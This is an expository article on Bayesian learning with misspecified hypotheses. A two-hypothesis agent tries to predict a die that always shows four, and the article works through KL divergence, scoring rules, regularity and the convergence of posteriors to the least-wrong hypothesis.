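# Misspecified hypothesis spaces: predicting a die that always lands on four with hypotheses about one and six

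## The die, the hypotheses and how prediction error is measured

In statistics, a set of hypotheses is misspecified when none of them gives the true probabilities of events. A learner with such a set can weigh the evidence correctly and still predict badly, because evidence only shifts its confidence among the hypotheses it already has. The problem arises in econometrics, the philosophy of science and wherever people fit models to data, usually alongside noise and a shortage of data. With a loaded die, the problem is small enough to work out by hand.

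Suppose a die always lands on four. Before each roll, an agent states a probability for every face. It considers only two hypotheses, that the die always lands on one and that it always lands on six. The agent sees each four clearly, remembers it and calculates correctly, so its only fault is the list of hypotheses it started with.

### Hypotheses, prior and posterior

A hypothesis here assigns a probability to every possible outcome of the rolls. "Always one" gives probability 1 to a one on every roll and probability 0 to the other five faces. "The die favours low numbers" is not yet a hypothesis in this sense, because it doesn't specify a probability for each face. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives any probability at all; statisticians also call it a "model" or "model class". The true distribution is the set of probabilities with which outcomes actually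 occur, and for this die it gives four probability 1. Neither "always one" nor "always six" matches it, so the agent's hypothesis space is misspecified. A space that included "always four" would be well specified, which learning theorists call "realizable".

The agent also assigns a probability to each hypothesis. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, say 1/2 for each hypothesis, and its posterior is the set it assigns after seeing the data. It forecasts the next roll by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by its current probabilities, and this forecast is called its predictive distribution. Before the first roll, the forecast is 1/2 for one, 1/2 for six and 0 for every other number. No hypothesis describes a die that lands sometimes on one and sometimes on six, so the agent's forecast can differ from every hypothesis it averages. But it always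 gives four a probability of 0, because every hypothesis does.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. For each hypothesis h and observed outcome x:

posterior of h = (prior of h × probability of x under h) / (predictive probability of x)

If the die showed a six, "always six" would have a posterior probability of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2) = 1 and "always one" would have 0, so the agent would be certain from then on. A four makes the denominator 0, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Any roll-by-roll calculation has this problem from the first roll.

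The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the observation. Bayes Bits Brains' *Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, an online tutorial, illustrates it with a detective who has a coin that is either fair or lands heads one time in four. She starts at odds of 2:1 that it is fair. Heads has probability 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/4 under the second, a ratio of 2:1, so one head moves her to 4:1, or 80%. She would also have moved to 80% if the two hypotheses had given heads probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, even though both would have forecast the head terribly. This matters for misspecified agents because the update depends only on how well the hypotheses predict relative to one another, not on how well any of them predicts in absolute terms.

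### Log loss

Log loss is the standard measure of how badly an agent forecasts. If the agent gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the penalty is log₂(1/q) bits. The penalty is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and about 6.6 bits for 1/100. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The penalty depends only on the probability the agent gave to the face that came up, not on how it spread the rest over the other faces.

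One reason to use a logarithm is that it rewards honest forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a penalty strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise her expected penalty only by stating exactly what she believes. They credit I. J. Good (1952) with the result that the log loss has this property. Some plausible alternatives lack it, including the simpler-looking penalty 1 − q. Under that penalty, a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she says 0.6 but only 0.40 if she says that rain is certain, so she does better by exaggerating. Under log loss, her expected penalty is 0.97 bits if she says 0.6 and infinite if she says that rain is certain.

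Other penalties are also strictly proper, including the squared error that weather forecasters have long used. The choice among them matters more for a misspecified agent than for a well-specified one. They all rank the true distribution first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. If every hypothesis is wrong, which one is least wrong therefore depends on the penalty. Log loss is especially suitable here because Bayes' rule in effect already uses it. Multiplying odds by a ratio of probabilities is the same as adding a difference of log losses to the logarithm of the odds, so after any number of rolls the agent's preference between two hypotheses depends only on its prior odds and the hypotheses' accumulated log losses.

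### KL divergence

Some loss is unavoidable. Nobody can forecast a fair die at less than log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits per roll on average, however well they know it. The interesting quantity is the loss above that minimum. Write P for the true distribution and Q for the forecast. A forecaster who uses Q loses log₂(1/Q(x)) when x occurs, and one who knew P would lose log₂(1/P(x)). Averaging the difference over what actually happens gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

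D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over the outcomes x, and an outcome with P(x) = 0 contributes nothing. A forecaster who knows P has an average loss equal to the entropy of P, and no forecaster can do better on average. The divergence is the extra average loss from forecasting with Q instead of P. For the die that always lands on four, the entropy is 0 and the sum has a single term, so the divergence is log₂(1/Q(4)).

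The true distribution, P, comes first in the divergence because it weights the forecast's error on each outcome by how often that outcome occurs. Swapping the two distributions can change the answer drastically. If the die always lands on four and the forecast treats it as fair, the divergence is 2.58 bits. If the die is fair and the forecast is "always four", the divergence is infinite.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P. The proof uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. We set t = Q(x)/P(x) for each outcome that can occur, multiply both sides by P(x) and add up the results. The left side becomes the negative of the divergence, times ln 2. The right side becomes the total probability that Q gives to those outcomes, minus 1, which cannot exceed 0. The divergence is therefore at least 0, and it equals 0 only if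 t = 1 for every outcome that can occur, which means Q = P. For the die, a forecast has zero error only if it gives four a probability of 1.

At the other extreme, the divergence is infinite whenever Q gives probability 0 to something that happens with positive probability. The agent with only "always one" and "always six" gives four probability 0, so its divergence is infinite. As Q(x) shrinks towards 0, log₂(1/Q(x)) grows without bound, and good forecasts of other outcomes can't offset it. A gambler who split all her money over the faces in proportion to this agent's forecast would put nothing on four and lose everything on the first roll. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a regular score for forecasts of categories as one that is always finite, except possibly after an outcome to which the forecaster gave probability 0.

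KL divergence also measures how fast evidence accumulates. If P is true, each observation gives on average D(P||Q) bits of evidence for P over Q, where one bit doubles the odds. If the detective's coin lands heads a quarter of the time, Bayes Bits Brains puts the average evidence against a fair coin at 0.19 bits per flip. She needs about five flips to get from 2:1 in favour of a fair coin to even odds, and about five more to reach 2:1 against.

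### When the truth is among the hypotheses

An agent with a better list of hypotheses, "always one" through "always six", gives each a prior probability of 1/6. Its first forecast is the same as for a fair die, 1/6 on every face. When the die lands on four, the prediction error is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Bayes' rule then gives "always four" a posterior of (1/6 × 1) / (1/6) = 1 and every other hypothesis 0. From the second roll on, the agent forecasts four with certainty and has zero prediction error, so its total error stays at 2.58 bits over any number of rolls. Over a hundred rolls, the average is less than 0.03 bits per roll.

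This one-time loss equals the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the truth. An agent that had given "always four" a prior of 1/1000 would instead have incurred a loss of about 10 bits, once, and then forecast just as well. A small prior increases the loss but doesn't prevent the agent from learning the truth.

This is a simple instance of a general guarantee called "merging of opinions", which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, reproduces the interpretation that closes their proof. In it, two people watch the same sequence of observations and need to agree only about which events have positive probability. Each is then certain that after enough observations their opinions will become close and remain so. "Close" means that, for any chosen tolerance, their probabilities eventually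 differ by no more than that amount for every event at once, including events that stretch over the whole future.

The result about merging opinions becomes a theorem about learning when one of the two opinions is the true distribution. The agent's forecasts of the future then merge with the truth if it gives positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows that when the hypotheses treat the observations as independent repetitions, as all the die hypotheses here do, this condition holds exactly when the prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth". Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* shows that two players of a repeated game whose beliefs about each other contain a grain of truth will eventually predict the play accurately.

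The guarantee can fail when its condition is not met. QuantEcon gives a simple example in which one agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, another is certain of 0.75, and neither considers any other hypothesis. Their forecasts for the next flip stay 0.45 apart however many flips they see. The agent with the die also fails the condition, because it gives probability 0 to "every roll is a four", which has true probability 1.

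When the condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees good forecasts, but it doesn't imply bad ones. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth, correctly claims only that the predictions "may never converge" in this case. For example, an agent that spreads its prior smoothly over every possible bias of a coin gives each exact bias probability 0, so it has no grain of truth in the strict sense. Its forecast for the next flip still approaches the true frequency, because it gives positive probability to biases arbitrarily close to the truth. (QuantEcon shows that its forecasts of the entire infinite future never merge with the truth, but few people need those.) The agent with the die has no hypothesis anywhere near "always four", and a separate argument is needed to explain why no amount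 of data makes up for this.

### Too little data, and chance

A forecaster can predict badly because it has seen too little data, even if its hypotheses are not misspecified. QuantEcon describes two agents who initially forecast heads with probabilities 1/9 and 8/9, for a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.65. Both agents' priors cover all possible biases. After n flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by 7/(n + 9), which is 0.78 at the start and about 0.01 after 600 flips. This kind of error shrinks as more data come in.

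Chance in the outcomes causes a separate loss, called entropy, which the KL divergence leaves out. Someone who knew that the coin lands heads with probability 0.65 would still lose 0.93 bits per flip on average, and neither more data nor better hypotheses would reduce that loss.

The sources of error are hard to tell apart from the size of the loss alone. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across different sets of forecasts because the weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, so a good score may only mean an easy task. Misspecification can also look like randomness. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that watches a coin strictly alternate between heads and tails but assumes independent flips with some fixed bias. The agent's forecast settles at 1/2, and it then loses about 1 bit per flip, as a perfectly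 informed forecaster would on a fair coin. But the alternating sequence is deterministic, so a forecaster with the right hypothesis would lose nothing.

The die that always lands on four has an entropy of 0, so all of the agent's loss is avoidable. Data is not scarce, since one roll was enough for the agent with six hypotheses. Any remaining error in the two-hypothesis agent's forecasts therefore comes from its hypothesis space.

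The example has two versions. In the strict version, the hypotheses are "always one" and "always six", and four has probability 0 under both. In the softened version, each hypothesis assigns the highest probability to its own face and a small positive probability to every other face, so a four is unlikely but possible.

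## What the agent believes after each four

### The strict version has no posterior

In the strict version, Bayes' rule divides 0 by 0 after the first four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as setting the agent's credence (degree of belief) to 0 in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiplying its other credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. A four rules out both hypotheses, so both credences become 0, and no factor can make them sum to 1.

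The encyclopedia therefore limits the procedure to evidence that is true in at least one of the possibilities under consideration. Textbooks often assume the same restriction. For example, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) assumes that every piece of information an agent might receive has a positive prior probability, which keeps Bayes' rule well defined.

The 0/0 means that Bayes' rule puts no constraint on the posterior. Without the division, the rule reads:

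posterior of h × predictive probability of four = prior of h × probability of four under h

Both sides of the equation are 0 whatever the posterior is, so the agent could keep assigning 1/2 to each hypothesis, become certain of "always six" or give up both without violating the rule.

Giving four a small probability under both hypotheses and letting it shrink to 0 doesn't settle what the agent should believe. The limit depends on how the two probabilities shrink relative to each other, which the strict version doesn't specify. The following cases assume equal priors and a single four. If both hypotheses give four probability ε, each has posterior 1/2, however small ε is. If "six" gives four probability 2ε and "one" gives it ε, the posterior of "six" is 2/3 at every ε. If "six" gives it ε and "one" gives it ε², the posterior of "six" approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

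Andrey Kolmogorov had a related method for conditioning on an event of probability 0, which approximates the event by a sequence of increasingly narrow events that all have positive probability. This can work for a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, but not for a die. A die has only six faces, so events that narrow down to "four" must eventually be exactly "four", which has probability 0.

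Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can have an opinion about what would follow from a four even if it gives four probability 0. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that such accounts let a proposition rise from probability 0 to any value if the evidence also had probability 0. An agent could thus start with no credence in "always four" and become certain of it after one roll. But it would need that conditional opinion before the roll, and the hypotheses "always one" and "always six" don't provide it.

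### How wrong the strict forecast is

As long as the agent uses only its two hypotheses, its forecast gives some probability w to one, 1 − w to six and zero to four. The KL divergence is infinite for every w, so we can't use it to rank these forecasts, but other measures stay finite.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Four has a true probability of 1 and a forecast probability of 0, so the distance is 1, the maximum possible, for every w.

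Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* gives its maximum as log 2, which is 1 bit. The formula is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M)

For the die, M gives four a probability of 1/2, one a probability of w/2 and six a probability of (1 − w)/2. Each positive probability in P or Q is twice the corresponding probability in M, so each KL divergence, and their average, is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This average also measures how much one outcome reveals about which of two equally likely sources produced it. Here, a single roll is enough to tell whether it came from the real die or from a die that followed the agent's forecast.

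QuantEcon warns that when two distributions barely overlap, this measure stays near its maximum and hardly changes as the model changes, so a training method that relies on small improvements can stall. If the distributions don't overlap at all, the measure doesn't change.

Squared error does distinguish between these forecasts because, unlike log loss, it depends on how they spread probability over the faces that didn't come up. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) describes a penalty that Bruno de Finetti used. A forecaster who gives an event probability x loses (x − 1)² if it happens and x² if it doesn't, and the penalties for different events add up. The sum over the six faces is the Brier score. When the die lands on four, the agent loses 1 for the four, w² for the one and (1 − w)² for the six, a total of 1 + w² + (1 − w)². This total is 2 if the agent is certain of either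 face and is lowest, at 1.5, when the agent splits its belief evenly.

| Forecast | KL divergence (bits) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of six | infinite | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 on one, 1/2 on six | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.48 on one, 0.48 on six, 0.01 on each other face | 6.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 1/6 on every face | 2.58 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
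| Certain of four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the probability of four from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the other three measures, but it lowers the KL divergence from infinity to 6.64 bits. KL divergence is the most sensitive of the four measures to the difference between "impossible" and "very unlikely", which also determines whether Bayes' rule works.

A more generous reading of the strict version lets the agent believe that the die lands on one with some fixed but unknown probability and on six otherwise. The agent then has infinitely many hypotheses instead of two, and it could learn the proportions of a die that landed only on one and six. But all of these hypotheses give four probability 0, so every average of them does too, and updating on the first four still gives 0/0.

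### Softened hypotheses that fit a four equally well

In the equal softened version, the hypothesis "one" assigns probability 0.95 to the face one and 0.01 to each of the other five faces. The hypothesis "six" does the same for the face six. With an even prior, the agent assigns probability 0.48 each to one and six, and 0.01 to each of the other four faces.

Bayes' rule now gives "six" a posterior of (1/2 × 0.01) / 0.01 = 1/2 after a four. A four is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same happens on every later roll, so an agent that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of "one" is still at 9 to 1 after a thousand fours.

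The agent can still learn from other outcomes. A single six would move it from even odds to 95 to 1 in favour of "six". If that six were a misreading, the agent would stay at 95 to 1 through any number of later fours, because both hypotheses give a four the same probability.

Both hypotheses give four a probability of 0.01, so the agent's forecast for four is 0.01 whatever the posterior. The divergence stays at log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits per roll, and the agent loses about 6,644 bits over 1,000 rolls. An agent that treated the die as fair and never updated would lose about 2,585 bits over the same rolls. Updating by Bayes' rule does not reveal this problem, because it does not involve comparing the actual loss with the loss that the agent expected.

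### Softened hypotheses that fit a four unequally well

Now suppose that "six" is a little less confident. It gives its own face 0.90 and every other face 0.02, while "one" keeps its 0.95 and 0.01. A four is twice as probable under "six" as under "one", so each four doubles the odds in favour of "six". From an even prior, the odds after n fours are 2ⁿ to 1, and the agent's forecast for another four is:

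(2ⁿ × 0.02 + 0.01) / (2ⁿ + 1)

| Fours seen | Odds of "six" to "one" | Posterior of "six" | Forecast for four | Forecast for six | Divergence (bits) | Total loss so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.0150 | 0.455 | 6.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.0167 | 0.603 | 5.91 | 6.06 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 | 0.0197 | 0.873 | 5.67 | 29.17 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.0200 | 0.899 | 5.64 | 57.44 |
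| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | nearly 1 | 0.0200 | 0.900 | 5.64 | 565.39 |

After ten fours, the agent is 99.9% sure of "six" and expects a six on the next roll with probability 0.90, although it has never seen a six. The fours favour "six" only because that hypothesis assigns more probability to faces other than its own. If "one" had been the less confident hypothesis, the same ten rolls would have made the agent nearly certain of "one". A strong prior only delays the result. An agent that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "one" reaches roughly even odds after ten fours and 1,000 to 1 in favour of "six" after about ten more.

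By then, both hypotheses have predicted the rolls badly in absolute terms. Ten fours in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ under "six" and 10⁻²⁰ under "one". As with the detective's coin, only the ratio of these probabilities affects the odds.

"Six" is the best available hypothesis, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and the agent finds it quickly. Over 100 rolls, the agent's total loss is only about 1 bit more than if it had been certain of "six" from the start. That 1 bit is the base-2 logarithm of one over the hypothesis's prior of 1/2. The other 564 bits come from the error floor, the smallest divergence that any forecast built from these hypotheses can reach. The two hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 to a four, and the agent's forecast is an average of these, so it can never exceed 0.02 and the divergence can never fall below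 log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits per roll.

Whether the agent's predictions have improved depends on the scoring rule. Its log loss per roll falls from 6.06 to 5.64 bits, but its Brier score worsens from 1.41 to 1.77 because it goes from splitting almost all its probability evenly between two wrong faces to putting almost all of it on one of them.

The agent's bets also get worse. Under a simple rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with credence a in an event will pay up to a × $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. By this rule, the agent would pay up to $45.50 for a ticket on six before the first roll and up to $89.91 after ten fours. The ticket never pays out, so an agent that acts on its credences loses more per ticket as it learns. Real people may act differently because they dislike betting or take ten fours as a reason to stop.

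### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The strict agent gives probability 0 both to observing a four and to the hypothesis "always four". The first zero makes Bayes' rule undefined when a four occurs. The second keeps the posterior for "always four" at 0 after any evidence to which the agent gave positive probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a finite ratio of probabilities. Softening the hypotheses gives the four a positive probability but leaves the prior for "always four" at 0.

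Statisticians have a maxim against such zeros, called Cromwell's rule. *Cromwell's Law*, a page from Cambridge's Understanding Uncertainty programme, presents it as the statistician Dennis Lindley's principle that nobody should give an event probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true, or probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Anyone who gives it probability 0 would have to remain unconvinced even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

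Philosophers call a similar requirement regularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that the credence in any logically consistent proposition should be greater than 0. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony separately argued for it in 1955 using bets. An agent that gives four probability 0 should see no harm in a contract that costs it $100 if the die lands on four and pays nothing otherwise, even though it can't gain from the contract and might lose. One objection in the encyclopedia is that a merely possible loss may not be so bad, but with this die the agent would lose $100 on every roll.

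David Lewis gave two further arguments in 1980. The first is that an agent should be able to learn anything that might be true, which the standard formula prevents when the evidence has probability 0. The second is that an agent that gives probability 0 to a possible truth will stubbornly refuse to believe it, whatever the evidence. The strict version illustrates the first argument, and the softened versions illustrate the second.

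Easwaran rejects both arguments. He answers the one about learning by blaming the formula, which he repairs with conditional probabilities of Popper's kind. He answers the one about stubbornness with a dilemma. If propositions with probability 0 can serve as evidence, the same repair lets them raise the probability of other propositions above 0. If they can't, an agent has no obvious reason to become confident of something that nobody could learn.

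The second half of this dilemma seems less convincing for the softened die. Nobody can observe that the die will land on four forever, but the agent can observe a thousand fours. That observation has positive probability under the agent's hypotheses, and it ought to count as evidence. Easwaran is thinking of infinitely precise propositions, such as a coin's bias being exactly 0.5. An agent can safely give those probability 0 if it gives positive probability to the range of values around them. The agent with the die also gives probability 0 to everything near "always four", including the hypothesis that four comes up nine times in ten.

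Easwaran's version of regularity forbids probability 0 only for propositions that are true in at least one possibility the agent recognises, so an agent that has never considered "always four" does not violate it. Faulting the agent requires the further premise that whatever is logically possible must also be a possibility for the agent. Easwaran keeps this premise separate from regularity.

Cromwell's rule helps with this die only if the agent applies it to hypotheses as well as to rolls. In both softened versions, the agent gives positive probability to every face and to every finite sequence of faces, so it considers a thousand fours in a row improbable but not impossible. After seeing them, it still forecasts four with probability 0.01 or 0.02.

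### Regularity over infinitely many possibilities

The main objection to regularity is that it is hard to satisfy when there are infinitely many possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin, and so gives each exact bias a credence of 0. Her state of mind doesn't seem incoherent. An uneven spread wouldn't avoid the problem. At most 100 mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/100 or more, at most 1,000 can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. The possibilities with positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list, but the possible biases of a coin are too numerous to list.

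Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, to preserve regularity. In the die example, this may achieve little. Suppose the agent gives "always four" an infinitesimal prior ε. In the strict version, the first four then has probability ε, all of it from "always four", so the posterior of "always four" is ε/ε = 1 and the agent learns the truth in one roll. In the equal softened version, each four multiplies the odds of "always four" by 100. After n fours, the odds are about ε × 100ⁿ, which is still infinitesimal for every finite n. The agent satisfies regularity, but its forecast for four stays at essentially 0.01 forever. With an ordinary prior of one in a million, "always four" would reach even odds after three fours.

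Easwaran makes the general point that a proposition with an infinitesimal credence can't gain a high one unless the evidence also had an infinitesimal or zero credence. Defenders of infinitesimals, who object that zero credences are too resistant to evidence, therefore face much the same objection themselves.

Infinitesimals also conflict with natural symmetries. Suppose a forecaster treats the rolls as independent and gives each a 0.01 probability of being a four. Her probability for endless fours from the first roll must be 0.01 times her probability for endless fours from the second roll. If the starting roll makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal, so both must be 0. Timothy Williamson published an argument of this form about coin tosses in 2007. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* concludes more broadly that regular probabilities can't stay the same under rigid movements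 such as shifts and rotations, even for simple sets of outcomes.

One can keep part of regularity without infinitesimals. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) argues that the usual examples, such as infinite sequences of tosses, don't arise in scientific practice. He also argues that classical probability can handle the cases that do arise if one chooses a distribution with "enough" regularity.

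In an earlier post, *Regularity*, Pruss (2019) starts from the plausible claim that a language can describe only countably many situations, meaning that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on. If only those situations matter, an ordinary probability distribution can give every possible one of them a positive probability. One such distribution comes from picking an outcome from each possible situation on the list and assigning these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

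"Every roll is a four" is easy to describe, so it would have some positive probability c. The agent would then give any number of fours in a row a probability of at least c, so its total log loss could never exceed log₂(1/c) bits, and its forecasts for four would have to approach 1. But c depends on an arbitrary ordering. If "every roll is a four" is the thousandth situation on the list, the agent could lose up to 1,000 bits, about as much as the agent in the equal softened version loses in 150 rolls.

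## Why unlimited data leaves the error in place

### A ceiling on every average

The agent's error persists because its forecast is a weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, so the probability it gives four can't exceed the highest that any hypothesis gives. More data changes only the weights, and this limit holds for any weights, whether or not Bayes' rule sets them. If no hypothesis gives four a probability above e, the KL divergence for this die is at least log₂(1/e) bits on every roll. In the unequal softened version, e = 0.02, so the floor is 5.64 bits.

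The argument assumes only that the forecast is a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, which is how *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) defines the predictive distribution. It doesn't depend on the number of rolls, the prior, or the rule for updating the weights. An agent that ignored the data, counted every roll twice, or got its weights from someone who knew how the die was loaded would face the same limit.

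Adding hypotheses doesn't help unless at least one gives four a probability above the ceiling. For example, the agent with the unequal softened hypotheses could add every mixture of the two. Each mixture describes a die that follows "six" with some probability θ on each roll and "one" otherwise. The agent would then have infinitely many hypotheses, but each gives four a probability of 0.01 + 0.01θ, which is never more than 0.02. Hypotheses whose forecasts depend on earlier rolls don't help either if none ever gives four a probability above e.

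The limit does not apply if an agent multiplies the two probabilities for each face instead of averaging them, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the equal softened hypotheses, one and six each get √(0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.097 before rescaling and every other face gets 0.01. After rescaling, four has a probability of 0.043, well above the ceiling of 0.01, and the divergence falls from 6.64 to 4.55 bits. The forecast improves because the hypotheses disagree about one and six, so multiplying lowers the probability of those faces and leaves more for the rest. The rolls contribute nothing to this improvement, since the agent could make the same forecast before the first roll. Treating the die as fair would still be better, at 2.58 bits.

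### Three parts of the loss

The average log loss of any forecast is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence of the forecast from it. For an agent with a limited hypothesis space, the divergence has two parts of its own:

average log loss = entropy + error floor + remainder

The remainder is the loss from not yet having the best weights, and it is the only part that more data can reduce.

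A short argument shows how small the remainder is. The probabilities that the agent gives to successive rolls multiply to the probability that it gave the whole sequence in advance, which Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, prove by splitting off one observation at a time. The probability of the whole sequence is a sum over the hypotheses, in which each hypothesis contributes its prior times the probability it gives the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives, for every hypothesis h and every sequence of rolls:

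agent's total loss ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1 / prior of h)

If h is the best available hypothesis, the agent's total loss exceeds the loss of that hypothesis by at most log₂(1/prior). That is why the agent with the unequal softened hypotheses loses at most 1 bit more than "six", whether it sees ten rolls or ten million. Spread over the rolls, it soon becomes negligible:

| Rolls | Entropy (bits per roll) | Error floor (bits per roll) | Remainder (bits per roll) | Floor as a share of the loss |
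|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.64 | 0.415 | 93% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.64 | 0.100 | 98% |
| 100 | 0 | 5.64 | 0.010 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.64 | 0.001 | 99.98% |

If the agent spreads its prior smoothly over infinitely many hypotheses, each one has a prior of 0 and the bound is useless as it stands. Martin and Hong's method instead groups all the hypotheses near the best one. The total excess over n rolls is then at most n times a chosen tolerance, plus log₂(1/m), where m is the total prior probability of the hypotheses whose divergence is within that tolerance of the smallest. They prove this first for spaces that contain the truth, then extend their results to misspecified ones.

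The agent that added every mixture of "one" and "six" is such a case. With an even prior over θ, its excess loss after n fours is about log₂((n + 1)/2) bits, which is 5.7 bits after 100 rolls and 9.0 bits after 1,000. The total keeps growing because the agent has to locate a point on a continuous scale, but the excess per roll falls towards 0.

The entropy is 0 for this die but can be higher for others. If a die lands on four and five equally often, the same agent again loses 5.64 bits per roll in the long run, because "six" gives each of those faces a probability of 0.02. One bit of that loss is entropy, so the floor is the remaining 4.64 bits.

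With both of these dice, the best weighted average of the hypotheses puts all its weight on "six", because "six" gives a higher probability than "one" does to every face that comes up. With some other dice, a mix of hypotheses forecasts better than any single hypothesis, and an agent that follows Bayes' rule may fail to settle on that mix.

### Which hypothesis the posterior settles on

The posterior of the unequal softened agent moved to "six", the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. The same happens for any finite list of hypotheses with a single best member. To see why, take two hypotheses A and B and suppose that the rolls are independent draws from the true distribution P. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, after n rolls x₁, …, xₙ:

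log₂(posterior odds of A to B) = log₂(prior odds of A to B) + Σ log₂(A(xᵢ)/B(xᵢ))

Now divide both sides by n. The prior odds are a fixed number, so their share shrinks to 0. What is left is the average of n independent quantities, and by the law of large numbers it approaches their expected value, Σ P(x) log₂(A(x)/B(x)). The ratio A(x)/B(x) equals P(x)/B(x) divided by P(x)/A(x), so the expected value is a difference of two divergences:

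(1/n) × log₂(posterior odds of A to B) → D(P||B) − D(P||A)

If A has the smaller divergence, the limit is positive and the odds in favour of A grow exponentially. If A has a smaller divergence than every other hypothesis, its odds against each of them grow without bound. Since there are finitely many hypotheses, A's posterior probability goes to 1.

The proof holds whether or not A is true. If A is true, then D(P||A) = 0 and the agent learns the truth. If every hypothesis is false, the posterior probability of the one with the smallest divergence approaches 1, just as it would if that hypothesis were true.

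For the unequal softened die, the divergences are 6.64 bits for "one" and 5.64 for "six". The difference of 1 bit per roll matches the doubling of the odds with each four. Every roll is a four, so the law of large numbers isn't needed.

A noisier die might land on four 90% of the time and on each other face 2% of the time. A two, three, four or five still doubles the odds in favour of "six", but a six multiplies them by 90 and a one divides them by 47.5, which undoes the effect of five or six fours. Over many rolls these jumps average out, and "six" gains about 0.98 bits per roll. After 1,000 rolls, its log odds will usually be within 80 bits of 978, so "one" has no realistic chance of recovering.

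In the equal softened version, the two divergences are equal, so neither hypothesis is better and the theorem doesn't pick a winner. In the strict version, both divergences are infinite, so their difference is undefined, like the 0/0 in Bayes' rule. If only one divergence is infinite, the posterior is still defined. For example, when "always one" competes with the softened "six", the first roll of four eliminates "always one" and leaves "six" with a posterior of 1.

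### Results for larger hypothesis spaces

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this problem without limiting it to finite lists of hypotheses. He showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the true distribution and where the prior puts its probability. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, restate the theorem in terms of KL divergence. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability 1 almost all of the posterior ends up arbitrarily close to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

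Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

Statisticians who don't use priors reach the same hypothesis through maximum likelihood, which chooses the hypothesis under which the observed data had the highest probability. In 1982, the econometrician Halbert White found that this estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, sketches the reason. The average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which is a constant minus the KL divergence, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence. The result requires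 a unique minimum and some smoothness conditions, for which the notes refer to White. With the unequal softened hypotheses, maximum likelihood would choose "six" after the first four and never change.

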